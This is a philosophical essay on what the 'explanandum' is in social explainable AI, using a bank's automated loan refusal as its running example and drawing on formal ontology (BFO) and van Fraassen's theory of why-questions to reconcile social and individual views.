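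Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave correctness out of the definition. Explanation methods simplify what a system did, and they think it is probably unreasonable to expect an explanation to be both completely faithful and readable by humans. People also accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of truth. Faithfulness can therefore help make a mental model coherent, but it isn't required. Instead, they propose a budget for searching for contradictions. An explanation is correct enough if a long enough search finds none, and society or regulators decide how long the search must be.

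They worry mainly about what explainees add to an explanation themselves. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed an undetected bump throws the car off the road and into a wall. To understand the crash, a person needs to know how the software represented the sign, what caused it to do so, and that the bump contributed without affecting the software's representation. If an explanation omits one of these, the explainee may fill the gap with a guess, often by imagining what a human would have done in the car's place. The applicant made this kind of guess in imagining a disapproving member of staff.

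The criterion locates success in the explainee's own representation, as the individual view requires, but the evidence comes from outside it. The neighbor's loan was not part of the applicant's representation until the applicant heard about it, and the bank would have granted it anyway. Without such outside observations, any consistent representation would pass, even a false one. The budget also matters. An applicant who knows two other borrowers could hold a false theory for years without finding a contradiction, whereas an auditor with thousands of decisions on file might refute it quickly.

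### Whether the representation is the target

People explain an AI's refusal only as they represent it, which is close to a truism, but it does not follow that they are explaining their representation. Tourists who photograph a bridge from different spots with different cameras get different pictures, but all of the pictures are of the bridge.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) distinguishes idealism from constructivism. Idealists hold that explanations exist only through mental construction, and not outside a human mind. Constructivists hold that people can *understand* reality only through mental constructions, which leaves open whether reality depends on them. The paper draws this distinction for explanations, but it also applies to explananda. The sorted physics problems and the three readings of one printout are good evidence for constructivism, but they don't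 support idealism. The claim that the explanandum is a mental representation requires something closer to idealism.

Mistaken representations are the clearest difficulty for the individual view. The applicant imagines a member of staff who disliked the file. If that representation were the explanandum, the clerk would have to explain why this person disliked the file, but there is no such person. A good clerk instead corrects the applicant by saying that nobody read the file. A representation needs correcting only if it represents something and gets it wrong. A psychologist might want the representation itself explained and ask why the applicant suspected the staff, but the applicant was asking about the loan.

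Defenders of the individual view can reply that an explainer can aim only at its own representations. The clerk cannot see the applicant's understanding and knows the refusal only through the clerk's own grasp of it, so every decision about what to say next depends on the clerk's models of both. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), from a group at Bielefeld, treats explaining as a series of decisions in which the best strategy changes with the system's beliefs about the explainee. Those beliefs are stored data, so if the program aims at anything, it seems to aim at something in that data.

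This reply confuses an aim with what guides it. A ship's navigator steers by a chart, but the aim is to reach the harbor, and if the chart is wrong the ship may end up on the rocks. Similarly, the driving instructors spoke to the students as they imagined them, and the lessons broke down because the students in the car were different. If the imagined students had been the target, the instructors would have succeeded.

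The reply is partly right. An explanation changes the applicant's representation of the refusal, not the refusal itself, so the clerk explains the refusal by working on that representation. Writers who use "explanandum" for a knowledge gap therefore have some reason to say that it belongs to the explainee, since one side of the gap is what that person now understands. But the other side is what they *should* understand, and that need not be in their head or be theirs to decide. Terfloth and colleagues point out that European data protection law calls for "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions. The law applies even to an applicant who has never heard of it and pictures no logic in the refusal.

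## The paradoxes each view seems to produce, and why the views seem to conflict

Some writers use language that suits both views. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) places explainability in a person's mind in its title, but defines it in the text as a "socially-grounded technology providing insights that lead to understanding". These descriptions are compatible, because a technology with social roots can have its effects in one person's mind. The two views of the explanandum are harder to combine, because it can hardly be both one thing that two people share and a separate, private thing for each of them.

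Booshehri and colleagues think that the social and individual views of the explanandum only appear to conflict. The four claims below are a reconstruction of that apparent conflict, not their wording.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

- *Sharing*: the conversation has one explanandum, which both parties address.
- *Timing*: the parties settle what the explanandum is only during the conversation.
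- *Confinement*: each party addresses only their own mental representation.
- *Difference*: the two representations differ.

Each claim is plausible in the bank example. The applicant and the clerk seem to be discussing the same refusal (Sharing). The question of why the bank counts house moves against applicants came up only as they talked (Timing). The clerk knows the refusal only through the clerk's own understanding of it (Confinement). The applicant pictures a disapproving member of staff, while the clerk pictures a form with a bad entry (Difference).

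Call the applicant's representation *a* and the clerk's *c*. Confinement implies that the applicant addresses only *a* and the clerk addresses only *c*. Sharing implies that they both address some *x*. Then *x* must be both *a* and *c*, so *a* and *c* are the same representation, which contradicts Difference.

The argument does not use Timing, which is surprising because Timing is the social view's most distinctive claim. The other three claims would conflict even if the bank had fixed the explanandum a week earlier. Timing is compatible with any two of them. Timing, Sharing and Difference can all hold if two people see the refusal differently but agree on a question about it. Timing, Confinement and Difference can all hold if the two people's private targets take shape as they talk. Timing, Sharing and Confinement can all hold only if their representations become the same.

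That last combination is consistent only if "the same" means "alike in content". Two people who know a poem by heart have two memories of it, however similar. If "the same" means "a single representation", the applicant and the clerk can never share one either, so Sharing and Confinement conflict even without Difference. On the looser reading, an explanation can still work without the two representations coming to match. When the applicant leaves the counter, the clerk still knows the bank's software and the applicant still knows why the move was necessary, and neither has to learn what the other knows. So we can't save all four claims by saying that the representations differ at the start of the conversation and match at the end.

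Supporters of the individual view avoid the contradiction by giving up Sharing, and supporters of the social view avoid it by giving up Confinement. Few people would give up Difference, since even physics problems look different to experts than to novices. Both responses lead to further puzzles. Most of these are also reconstructions from what the views imply, but Plato stated one of them about inquiry in general, and another rests on Deppermann's claim that understanding is private.

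### Paradoxes of the social view

The applicant begins by asking, "Why did you refuse my loan?" If only the conversation creates what must be explained, this question was not about anything when the applicant asked it. Yet the clerk's reply about the score and the threshold was clearly relevant to something.

The clerk's side of the conversation is just as puzzling. In their earlier paper on understanding, Booshehri and colleagues write that to give an explanation, human explainers "must be able to understand the explanandum", the thing to be explained. Supporters of the social view add that the explanandum might not exist before the conversation. Together, these claims seem to prevent the clerk from starting, because the clerk must understand the explanandum before explaining it, but there is nothing to understand until the explaining is under way. There is also a threat of regress, because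 if people have to talk to settle on a topic, that talk needs a topic too.

*Emergent, not Immanent* (2026), which applies Karen Barad's ideas to XAI, criticizes methods that treat explanations as "pre-existing entities awaiting discovery by a human observer". This criticism is about explanations, so a reader can accept it and still think that the refusal existed before anyone explained it. Someone who extended the criticism to explananda, the things being explained, would have to say what the applicant's opening question was about.

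A second puzzle concerns negotiation. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates describes a dilemma: people can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. On the social view, the applicant helps decide what needs explaining and so seems to face the same dilemma. An applicant who doesn't know to ask about time at the current address will ask about income, and one who does know would hardly need the clerk.

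Few philosophers now accept Plato's own answer, that the soul remembers what it learned before birth, but his demonstration of it is more useful. Socrates asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square whose sides are two feet long. The boy tries four feet, which gives 16 square feet, and then three feet, which gives nine. He can't name the right length, but he knows it must give eight square feet, so he can see that both guesses are wrong. In the same way, the applicant can ask about "whatever brought my score below 0.50" without knowing what that was.

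An even less detailed description can be enough to begin with. In their study of the board game Quarto, Terfloth and colleagues excluded explainees who already knew the game. They told the others that someone would come in and explain a board game, and asked them to take an active part. An explainee told this much can identify the target as "the game you are about to explain" and start asking about it.

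But people can describe an unknown thing only if they suspect it exists. The applicant doesn't know that a home address might stand in for ethnicity, so won't ask about it. If the clerk doesn't know either, or knows and keeps quiet, they can talk at length without making it part of what they explain. The person who knows more therefore has more control over the explanandum, even when both are free to ask anything.

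The social view also makes it hard to see how two people could agree on the wrong target. Suppose the applicant says that income must have been the problem, the clerk agrees in a hurry, and they spend ten minutes on why the income was too low. In fact, income lowered the score by only 0.02, while time at the address lowered it by 0.06. Without the income deduction, the applicant would have scored 0.48, and the bank would still have refused. Without the address deduction, the score would have been 0.52. They discussed the wrong thing, but if agreement fixes the explanandum, income became the right thing to discuss as soon as they agreed on it.

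Some agreements settle the matter they are about. When a buyer and a seller agree on a price, that is the price, and although either may regret it, neither can be mistaken about what it is. But two detectives who agree on a culprit can both be mistaken. Supporters of the social view seem to need agreement to determine what an AI explanation must explain, as it determines a price, while still allowing that people can agree on the wrong thing, as the detectives can.

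### Paradoxes of the individual view

The applicant says the bank refused the loan because the applicant is self-employed, and the clerk says this had nothing to do with it. They appear to disagree. But if each is talking about their own representation, both may be right, and they disagree no more than two people describing different dreams. The clerk would also be unable to explain the applicant's explanandum, because the clerk has access only to the clerk's own.

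Two people can have similar representations of different targets. Suppose the bank turns down two strangers on the same morning, and both imagine the same disapproving member of staff. Their pictures match, but there are two refusals, and the correct explanation of one may be wrong for the other. The applicant and the clerk, by contrast, share a target even though they picture the refusal differently.

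The Quarto study is a good test case because Terfloth and colleagues kept the game out of the room while people explained it. Explainers had to work from memory, and the pair had no object to point to. This should favor the individual view, but the paper calls Quarto itself "the explanandum of the study" and describes a game with 16 pieces and a board of 16 squares. An explainer who remembered only 12 pieces would have been wrong about Quarto. If the explanandum were the explainer's memory, the same words would have correctly described a smaller game.

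Another difficulty is that an explainer would have to match something in the explainee's mind that nobody else can observe. Deppermann's claim about privacy concerns understanding, so the puzzle also needs the premise that explainers aim at the explainee's representation. If they do, the clerk has to match that representation, but nobody can check whether the clerk has succeeded.

People's public reactions may also mislead. Henri de Jongste distinguishes private mental models, which people need in order to understand what is happening to them, from public ones. People can't reveal all of their private thoughts, feelings and desires, so they convert their private models into versions they can share. With a queue behind them, the applicant may say "I see, thank you" while still suspecting prejudice, and the clerk may then believe that the explanation worked.

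An explainer's confidence in their assumptions about the explainee is a poor guide to whether those assumptions are right. In interviews with nine explainers, Schaffer and colleagues found that such assumptions began vague and turned into strong beliefs as the explanation went on, which could happen whether or not they were right.

Even so, an explainer can reach a private target without observing it directly. Booshehri and colleagues describe how linguists mark a listener's nods and words on the timeline of a recording, and how an artificial agent can turn such signals into a running estimate of the listener's understanding. The clerk could ask the applicant to predict whether a higher income alone would be enough next time. An applicant who says yes has misunderstood, even if they thanked the clerk politely. The private target is therefore no longer a paradox, though it remains a practical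 problem because these estimates can be wrong.

The individual view has its oddest consequence when an explanation succeeds. Suppose the applicant pictures a disapproving member of staff before the explanation and a table of points after it. If the explanandum was the first picture, the explanation eliminated what it was supposed to explain, whereas a failed explanation would have left it intact. If the explanandum was the second picture, there was nothing to explain until the explanation was over.

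Physical events don't depend on being explained. The mercury in Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer drops whether or not anybody explains why. The applicant, too, can tell a friend the next day, "Now I understand why they refused me," which makes sense only if the refusal stayed the same while the applicant's understanding of it changed.

### Holding the terms fixed

These puzzles look different once "explanandum" has a single meaning. The word can refer to an event or object, a question, a mental representation or a knowledge gap. If "addressing" something means having it as one's explanandum, the four claims hold up as follows in the loan case.

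| Claim | Event or object | Question | Mental representation | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | True | True if both take up the same question | False | True if both work on the applicant's gap |
| Timing | False | True of questions that first arise in the talk | Partly true: people arrive with a picture and revise it | True if the talk sets the goal |
| Confinement | False | False | True | False |
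| Difference | True | True | True | True |

Each of the four claims is true in at least one column, but the four are never all true in the same column. A reader who switches between meanings can therefore find each claim convincing in turn and conclude that the explanandum is paradoxical, but the contradiction disappears if the reader keeps to one meaning.

The puzzle about the opening question disappears if the explanandum is the refusal, because that is what the applicant was asking about. It also disappears if "constructing" an explanandum means selecting it, because the clerk and the applicant then choose among things that were already true, such as the effect of income and the effect of the address. If the explanandum is a question, the applicant arrived with one, and new questions replaced it as the two talked. This also stops the regress, because the applicant's first question gave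 them a topic they didn't have to negotiate.

The clerk can also satisfy the requirement to understand the explanandum before explaining it. Understanding the refusal was enough to answer the first question. When the applicant asked why the bank treats moving house as a bad sign, the clerk didn't understand why and so couldn't explain it, as the requirement implies.

Two of the individual view's puzzles arise only if the explanandum (the thing to be explained) is a mental representation. If it is the refusal, the applicant and the clerk disagree about the same event, and explaining that event successfully doesn't make it disappear. If it is a knowledge gap, a successful explanation does remove it, but this is no more a problem than a payment removing a debt.

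The knowledge-gap reading is complicated by Schaffer and colleagues' finding that explainers often ended the explanation even though they thought the explainee still had gaps in their knowledge. If they were aiming to close every gap, they knowingly stopped early. They may instead have decided when to stop based on the task the researchers had set, which was to explain the game so that the other person could potentially win. Someone can win at Quarto without knowing everything about it. In this study, then, the goal that decides which gaps matter came from the researchers, before the pair met.

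Confusion over "constructed" makes the two views look further apart than they are. When supporters of the individual view say that each person constructs the explanandum, they usually mean that each person represents it. Supporters of the social view usually mean that people select it together, or that by talking they create a question nobody had asked. In one conversation, the applicant can form a private picture of the refusal, choose with the clerk to talk about the address, and come up with a new question on hearing the answer.

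The puzzle about wrong agreements is only partly a matter of words. If the explanandum is a question, agreement can determine which question it is, but not whether its presuppositions are true. The applicant and the clerk can't be wrong about having taken up the question "Why was the income too low to get the loan?", because taking it up together made it their question. But it presupposes that the income stopped the applicant from getting the loan, and their agreement can't make that true.

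If the explanandum is a knowledge gap, a harder problem is who decides what the applicant *should* understand. Suppose the clerk and the applicant agree that it is enough to know when to apply again. The auditor thinks the applicant should also know that the bank may be using addresses as a stand-in for ethnicity, because the applicant could then complain. If the agreement between the clerk and the applicant sets the standard, the auditor has no grounds for calling the explanation incomplete. If the law or the applicant's interests set it, part of the gap existed before the conversation, and the applicant may leave without discovering it. A definition of "knowledge gap" doesn't settle which of these standards should apply.

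Meno's puzzle still arises at the same point, because the applicant can't ask for the missing information about addresses without suspecting that there is something to ask about. The puzzle remains whether we call the explanandum a question or a gap. It also remains if we call the explanandum the refusal, since an applicant can know which refusal is at issue and still not know what to ask about it.

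Even when a theory defines its terms carefully, people in a conversation can misunderstand which question is being asked. When the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse my loan?", the clerk may hear a request for the cause, while the applicant wants the bank to justify itself. Both may think they agree on the question. The clerk mentions the address. The applicant, who lives there to look after their parents, takes this as an admission that the bank punishes people for doing so, and the clerk can't understand why a correct answer has made the applicant angry. Whether explananda are social or individual, people need some way to find out that they are answering different questions, which is one reason researchers study common ground.

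## A solution from formal ontology

If the conflict arises partly because "explanandum" has several meanings, it may help to make writers state what kind of thing they mean. Booshehri and colleagues use formal ontology for this. In computer science, an *ontology* defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations that can hold between them, precisely enough for software to reason with. A hospital might have one for diseases and a power company one for power plants. A *top-level* ontology supplies the most general categories, under which specialists place their own terms, so that data from different projects can be combined.

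BFO is a top-level ontology developed by the philosopher Barry Smith and others. Biomedical researchers have widely adopted it, and the International Organization for Standardization published it as a standard in 2021.

### BFO's categories at the bank

BFO first divides everything into continuants and occurrents, and nothing can be both. A *continuant*, such as the applicant or the bank's computer, lasts through time and is wholly present at every moment it exists. An *occurrent* happens, and has earlier and later parts. Most occurrents that matter here are *processes*, such as the applicant's conversation with the clerk or the computer's run that ended in a refusal. The instant at which a process begins or ends is a *process boundary*.

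Continuants fall into three groups according to what they depend on. An *independent continuant*, such as the applicant, the clerk or the sheet of paper, needs no bearer.

A *specifically dependent continuant* depends on one particular bearer and can't move to another. For example, if the applicant has a headache and the clerk gets one too, there are two headaches. This group includes qualities, such as the color of the paper, and *realizable entities*, which are manifested only in certain processes. The glass in Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer has a *disposition* to expand when heated, because of its physical makeup. A *role*, by contrast, comes from the bearer's circumstances. The clerk has the role of clerk because of an employment contract, and could lose it without any physical change.

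A *generically dependent continuant* needs some bearer, but no particular one, so it can exist in several copies. The score of 0.46 is on the bank's disk, the clerk's screen and the applicant's letter. It still exists if the applicant burns the letter, but not if every copy is destroyed. In each copy, a quality of some physical thing, such as a pattern of ink, *concretizes* the score. The credit model is also generically dependent, because the bank can install the same software on a new machine.

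### Explanation as a process

Miller had separated the process of explaining from its product, but without a theory of what processes are. In their 2024 paper, Booshehri and colleagues use BFO to classify the explanation as a process and its product, the explanans, as a continuant. They leave the explanans for later work. An explanation therefore unfolds in phases and never exists as a whole at any one moment. The printed list of what lowered the applicant's score is an explanans because all of it exists at once, while the explanation is the ten minutes of talk around it.

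The Explanation Ontology, by Chari and colleagues, classifies an explanation as an object, meaning something that can be identified completely at any instant when it exists. By that definition, the printed list could be an explanation. A later article, *Explanation Ontology*, presents the scheme as a general-purpose representation for supporting user-centered explanations. Treating explanations as objects suits a designer choosing which types a system should offer, because objects can be catalogued and compared. It suits the "moving target" less well. When the applicant stops asking about income and starts asking about the bank's reasons, either scheme can be used to record two explanations with two targets, but only the process scheme can be used to record a single explanation whose target changed halfway through.

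A process can have several strands. During the conversation, the applicant talks, looks at the screen and frowns. Booshehri and colleagues treat each measurable strand as a *process profile*, a category that Smith proposed but that the published standard doesn't yet include. Two researchers can study the same explanation, one by examining the sequence of questions and answers and the other by examining the direction of the applicant's gaze.

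The paper also classifies understanding as a process. Its argument starts from a remark by the philosophers Grimm and Hannon that understanding is a "cognitive accomplishment". In a standard classification of events, climbing a mountain is an accomplishment, because it takes time and may culminate. Reaching the top is an achievement, which is instantaneous, and knowing the shortest way up is a state. If understanding is like the climb, it is a process, and an "aha" moment is like reaching the top. The paper therefore classifies such moments as process boundaries.

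Treating understanding as a process seems incomplete. An applicant who understands the refusal still understands it while asleep, when they are no longer working anything out. BFO can account for this, since the applicant could have acquired a disposition, for example to give the right answer when a friend asks why the bank refused. Their understanding would then be this disposition, and coming to understand would be the process that produces it.

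To illustrate how understanding might grow, Booshehri and colleagues give an equation with one curve for each level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research. The levels are knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation.

y_i = 0.5 + log_{m_i}(t + 2) × (1 + 0.1 sin(n_i π t / 10))

Here *t* is time and *i* is the level, from 1 to 6. The base of the logarithm, m_i, increases from 2 for knowledge to 13 for evaluation, so the higher levels grow more slowly. The sine term adds small fluctuations whose frequency depends on n_i. Over ten units of time, knowledge rises from 1.5 to about 4.1, while evaluation rises only from about 0.8 to 1.5. The authors say that the equation is for illustration rather than precise modeling, so the numbers aren't evidence about real explainees. But the curves describe someone's understanding of "some specific explanandum", which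 assumes that the explanandum stays the same throughout. If the applicant changes the question halfway, it is unclear what the second half of each curve measures.

In the 2024 paper, understanding is a private process, but the nods, frowns and questions that reveal it are parts of the explanation, which both people take part in. BFO allows two processes to occupy the same region of space and time. Smith's example is someone who gets warmer while running down a street. The applicant's nod and understanding can likewise happen together without being the same process. The scheme therefore allows one conversation to include both something individual and something social, and one could try the same approach with the explanandum.

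### The 2025 and 2026 papers

The 2025 paper extends the analysis to seven terms: explanandum, explanans, understanding, explanation, explainer, explainee and context. In its abstract, Booshehri and colleagues mention one idea that could help resolve the paradox about the explanandum, though they don't set out their solution there. They describe some entities in Social XAI as "multifaceted", with a continuant facet and an occurrent facet, and give explanation as their example. In 2026, the same three researchers published *An Ontology of Explanation for Social Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in the proceedings of the next conference in the series.

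Someone could say that the social view describes the explanandum's occurrent facet (the process in which people settle what to explain) and that the individual view describes a continuant facet (the picture in each person's head). Because BFO doesn't allow one entity to be both a continuant and an occurrent, the facets would have to be two entities that share a name, and the word "explanandum" would be ambiguous. The 2024 paper also treated explanation as two entities when it gave the lasting part its own name.

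### A reconstruction: one question in two minds

A more ambitious solution uses generic dependence. It is a reconstruction from BFO's categories, not the solution in the 2025 paper.

It needs some definitions, which *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, an ontological analysis, supplies:

- A *representation* is a quality that is about some portion of reality, or that someone intends to be about one.
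- A *cognitive representation* is a representation that depends on an anatomical structure in an organism's cognitive system. In a person, that is presumably part of the brain.
- An *information content entity* is generically dependent on some material thing, and a quality of that thing, which is about a portion of reality, concretizes it.

Suppose that the applicant and the clerk are both wondering what brought the score below 0.50. Call this question *Q*. The solution distinguishes three layers:

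1. The refusal is a process, which ended before the conversation began.
2. *Q* is an information content entity, and it is about the refusal.
3. The applicant has one cognitive representation that concretizes *Q*, and the clerk has another.

Everything in the third layer belongs to one person, as the individual view requires. The second layer contains one thing that both people have, as the social view requires. In the earlier example of two people who know a poem by heart, BFO has one category for their two memories and another for the poem, which exists in both memories and on the page.

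The reconstruction also works when the explainer is a machine, because a pattern in a server's memory can concretize *Q* just as ink can. The applicant and the chatbot can then have the same question, even if only the applicant has a mind. A strict individual view would leave the chatbot without an explanandum, because a chatbot has no anatomical structure and so can't have a cognitive representation in the sense defined above.

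### Whether this does more than rename the parties

Much of this solution is renaming. Calling the refusal a process and the applicant's picture of it a cognitive representation resolves the puzzles about the opening question and about successful explanations, but distinguishing an event from a representation of it had already resolved them.

The reconstruction does better on the central contradiction, between the claim that people address a shared explanandum and the claim that each addresses only their own representation. The contradiction relied on the assumption that people who address only their own representations address nothing in common. With concretization, they can have *Q* in common, because each person can take it up by thinking about the refusal in their own way.

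This solution requires weakening the second claim, which now says that people address *Q* only *through* their own representations, rather than that they address only those representations. Supporters of the individual view may accept the change, since most of their evidence, such as the sorted physics problems, supports only the weaker version. But BFO alone gives them no reason to make this concession.

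Another limit is that two representations can concretize the same thing only as far as their content matches. The applicant's picture of a disapproving member of staff and the clerk's picture of a bad entry on a form don't match, so they can't be two copies of one picture, though both are about the same refusal. The reconstruction therefore needs concretization to connect people who have the same question, and aboutness to connect people who picture the same event differently. A slogan such as "one explanandum in several minds" covers only concretization.

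It is also hard to tell when two people have the same question. One can compare copies of a computer file bit by bit and copies of a poem word by word, but nobody can compare the states of two people's brains in this way. When the applicant wants a justification and the clerk hears a request for a cause, they understand the same sentence as different questions. An ontologist can record whether they share a question, but someone has to study the conversation to find out.

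The reconstruction also doesn't show that explananda are socially constructed. A generically dependent continuant can have many bearers, but it needs only one. If a leaflet prompts a question in the applicant at home, that question has only one bearer. Other people can come to share it without having helped to make it. Supporters of the social view who think that conversation constitutes explananda would need a further argument about how particular questions arise.

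Formal ontology leaves the remaining puzzles mostly unsolved. Meno's puzzle, about how to ask for something one doesn't know exists, concerns what the applicant has reason to suspect, and classifying a suspicion doesn't produce it. Ontology also does little to resolve the dispute over what the applicant *should* understand. It can classify both the law and the goal that the clerk and the applicant agree on as information content entities, but that shared category doesn't determine which takes priority.

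### Whether being an explanandum is a role

The reconstruction treats a question as the explanandum. Many people may find it more natural to treat the refusal itself as the explanandum. On this reading, the refusal existed before anyone wanted to explain it and became an explanandum when the applicant asked, just as a person exists before a lease makes them a tenant.

This would suit both sides of the dispute about timing, because the role could begin with the conversation even if its bearer already existed. It would also fit the 2024 paper, in which Booshehri and colleagues describe explainers and explainees as material entities that take on those roles in a dialogue. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper about systems that explain themselves, gives the example of a smart home app that explains the behavior of a smart coffee machine. Here the app is the explainer and the machine is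 the explanandum, but the two can switch places in other situations, which suggests that explainer and explanandum are both roles.

Ontologists face a related choice about artifacts. They can hold that when a potter shapes some clay, a new thing comes into being, a pot constituted by the clay but distinct from it. In *The interconnection between artifacts and realizable entities*, Toyoshima and colleagues instead assume a "continuity view", partly to simplify their exposition. They also leave open whether words like "paperweight" always refer to artifacts in their strict sense. "Explanandum" seems closer to "paperweight" than to "pot", because a stone can become a paperweight without being reshaped, just as a refusal can become an explanandum without changing.

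But this reading is difficult in BFO because a role is specifically dependent, and only an independent continuant can bear it. This rule excludes most of what an applicant might want explained.

| In the loan case | BFO category | Can it bear a role? |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant, the clerk, the bank's computer | Independent continuant | Yes |
| The applicant's picture of the refusal | Specifically dependent continuant | No |
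| The score, the credit model, the question *Q* | Generically dependent continuant | No |
| The refusal | Occurrent (process) | No |

If being an explanandum is a role in BFO's sense, the coffee machine and a wooden Quarto set can bear that role, but the refusal, the score, the question and the credit model can't. The role would therefore cover hardware but exclude most of what XAI researchers want to explain, including the credit model, which is the most obvious target of an AI explanation.

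Some users of BFO want to let generically dependent continuants bear roles. They can point out that people speak of a file serving as training data or a document serving as evidence. These uses look like roles, since they depend on circumstances and the file or document doesn't change when they end. If the bank moves its training data to a new disk, the data are still training data, so the role seems to belong to the file rather than to either disk.

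The case for keeping the rule is that a role depends on the circumstances of a particular bearer, which can differ greatly between copies. The applicant's score may be on the clerk's screen, where the clerk and the applicant are trying to make sense of it, and also on a backup disk that nobody has looked at for months. If the score itself had the role of explanandum, it would have that role on the backup disk too, which seems odd. A defender of the rule can assign the role to the screen instead.

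That would be a poor solution for explananda. If the clerk reads the score on a screen and the applicant reads it in a letter, the screen and the letter would each have their own role. There would again be two explananda, divided by medium rather than by person, and no shared target.

A better solution is to treat being an explanandum as a relation. Something is the explanandum of a particular explanation when the participants are trying to explain it. A dead poet can become the subject of a thesis without acquiring any new quality or role, and a finished refusal can become the subject of a conversation in the same way. This works for processes, scores, software and coffee machines, and it doesn't require changing BFO's rule. The conversation puts something, usually something older, into this relation without creating a new thing called an explanandum. This supports the claim that people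 settle together what to explain, but not the claim that the object of explanation might not exist beforehand.

### What BFO leaves out

BFO's developers intend it to classify reality rather than people's ideas of reality. A medical ontology based on it should have a category for fractures, not for doctors' concepts of fractures. This doesn't rule out the individual view, because mental representations are also part of reality. The applicant's belief that a member of staff disliked the file is real, and an ontologist can classify it as a cognitive representation. BFO doesn't cover the member of staff, because that person doesn't exist.

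BFO's commitment to reality does mean that it isn't neutral between the two views. The first layer of the reconstruction contains a refusal that exists whatever anyone thinks about it. A follower of von Glasersfeld, who holds that nobody can compare knowledge with the world, would ask how the ontologist could know what belongs in that layer. Booshehri and colleagues soften the commitment by accepting *fallibilism*, the principle that new evidence can overturn any scientific statement, and *perspectivalism*, the principle that several theories may describe a topic accurately without reducing to one ontology. They suggest that each discipline could then maintain its own module. For the explanandum, that might mean one module for sociologists and another for psychologists. But perspectivalism applies only to accurate theories, and two theories that contradict each other can't both be accurate,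 so someone would still have to show that the social and individual views are compatible.

Explanations also often concern things that didn't happen. The applicant may ask what the score would have been after two years at the address. No score of 0.52 exists until the clerk enters the application again. BFO can handle this case fairly well, because the bank's computer, with the model installed, already had a disposition to return 0.52 for those inputs. It is less clear how BFO should handle a knowledge gap, which is partly an absence, because BFO doesn't categorize absences. An ontologist could list what the applicant now believes and the goal someone has set for them, both of which exist, and treat the gap as a comparison between the two.

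Mistaken questions are harder still. Suppose the applicant writes to the bank, "Please explain why your colleague disliked my file," but the colleague did not dislike it. The letter can still be a representation, since that definition includes qualities that someone only intends to be about something. The definition of an information content entity is stricter and requires a quality that really is about a portion of reality. Parts of the letter meet this definition, because the file and the bank exist, but the question as a whole does not, because there was no dislike. On a strict reading, the applicant's question has no explanandum, even though the clerk still has to reply to it.

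## Solutions from the theory of questions and of conversation

The reconstruction from BFO treats the explanandum as a question that two people can share, but it gives no test for whether they are asking the same question. Philosophers who study why-questions have proposed such a test.

### The explanandum as a why-question

In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that the term "explains" is "radically context-dependent". Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from the same book, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts:

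- The *topic* is the statement that the questioner takes to be true and wants a reason for, such as "Adam ate the apple."
- The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Someone may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't refuse it, but not why he didn't choose a pear.
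- The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason the questioner wants, such as a cause, a motive or a purpose.

Two people are asking the same question if all three parts of their questions match. When the applicant wants the bank to justify the refusal and the clerk hears a request for its cause, their questions have the same topic but different relevance relations. Van Fraassen adapts a similar case from Aristotle. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed. The answer is normally cheeky, because the father wants to know what the light is on for. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is what he needs to know.

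The loan case shows how much an explanation depends on the contrast class. If the amounts on the bank's printed list add up, the applicant's 0.46 is 0.53 (a typical application) − 0.06 (address) − 0.02 (income) + 0.01 (repayment record). The topic is always that this bank refused this applicant this week, but the applicant could compare the refusal with any of three other decisions.

| Why did the bank refuse this loan, when... | Score in the other case | Answer |
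|---|---|---|
| it gave the same applicant a loan last year? | 0.53 + 0.00 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.51 | The recent move |
| it gave a loan to a cousin who moved in the same month? | 0.53 − 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.51 | The applicant's lower income |
| another bank with the same model said yes? | 0.46 | The threshold, which is 0.50 here and 0.45 there |

"Your income is too low" doesn't explain why the applicant was refused a loan this year but got one last year, when they earned even less. "You moved recently" doesn't explain why the applicant was refused but their cousin wasn't, since the cousin moved too. Nothing about the applicant can explain why this bank refused and the other didn't, since both banks had the same details and the same score. All three questions are about the same refusal, but each compares it with something different. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* accordingly defines an explanandum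 as a fact "embedded in a contrast class".

Van Fraassen argues that a complete explanation cannot just combine all these answers. He uses an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which several people explain a death on the road. A physician blames a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as they were and imagines a clear view, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as they were and imagines better brakes, and nobody can do both at once. Van Fraassen concludes that even an omniscient being with no particular interests would have no explanation.

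According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber think that why-questions don't always involve a contrast. They hold that a merely curious person can ask why something happened without having an alternative in mind, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that, properly understood, the contrastive and non-contrastive readings are equivalent. One could, for instance, put the contrast into the topic and ask why the bank refused the applicant and accepted the cousin. The result in the loan case would be the same, because there would still be three questions with three answers. A bigger gap is that van Fraassen's theory covers only why-questions. The applicant also asked whether waiting would help, which is a what-if question, and Miller says explanations can answer those too.

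### What this does for the paradoxes

Two people can share a question while picturing the refusal differently. Van Fraassen's theory adds a precise account of how the question changes as they talk. When the applicant stops thinking about last year and brings up the cousin, the topic stays the same, but the new contrast class makes it a different question.

The theory also handles Meno's dilemma about asking for what one doesn't know. For van Fraassen, a question *arises* in a context if the background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every possible answer. The background knowledge need not include the answer, so the applicant, who knows that the bank refused the loan, can ask why. But the theory doesn't help an applicant who has no idea that addresses might stand in for ethnicity.

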